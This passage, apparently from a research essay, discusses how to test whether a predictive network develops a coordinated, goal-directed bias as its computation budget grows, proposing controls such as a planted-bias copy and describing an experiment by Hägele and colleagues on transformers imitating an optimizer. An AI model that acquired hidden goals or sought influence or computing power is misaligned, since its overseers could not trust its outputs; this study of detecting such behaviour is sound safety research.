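| Shrinks as the budget grows | Shrinks | Better inference |
| Stays the same | Shrinks | A stored habit, or a gap in the data |
| Grows in one direction | Shrinks | A coordinated bias that uses the extra computation |
| Grows | Grows | A general fault in the loop |

Even the third pattern would need a follow-up, because a network's account of itself can also be wrong. The researchers could reword the questions and train several copies from different starting weights to see whether the bias persists. They should also train one copy with a planted bias, to confirm that the test can detect it. Another copy should be trained with rewards for outcomes, to separate the effect of reward from that of the budget.

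Detecting an average error as small as two percentage points from yes-or-no outcomes takes about 5,000 resolved questions when the events are close to even odds. Comparing the network's own forecasts at two budgets requires far fewer. If forecasts typically change by ten points between budgets, about 200 questions are enough to detect an average shift of two points. However, this comparison does not distinguish a bias from a correction unless the questions come from a simulated world with known posteriors.

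In an experiment that comes fairly close, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with up to 5 million parameters to predict, digit by digit, the next step of a simple optimizer minimizing a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. They then fed each network's predictions back in for up to 2,048 steps. The setup had no reward for outcomes, no human text to imitate and no prompt to supply a motive.

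The share of error from variance rose as the networks took more steps, and larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. In this setting, then, running a predictor for longer led more to random drift than to consistent pursuit of a goal. But the training data already contained an optimizer with a fixed target, so the experiment measured how well the networks imitated a given objective, not whether they would acquire another. Each extra step was also another move in the task, whereas an inference network would use extra steps to refine a single answer. And the environment was a single mathematical function, with no people to influence and no computing power to gain.
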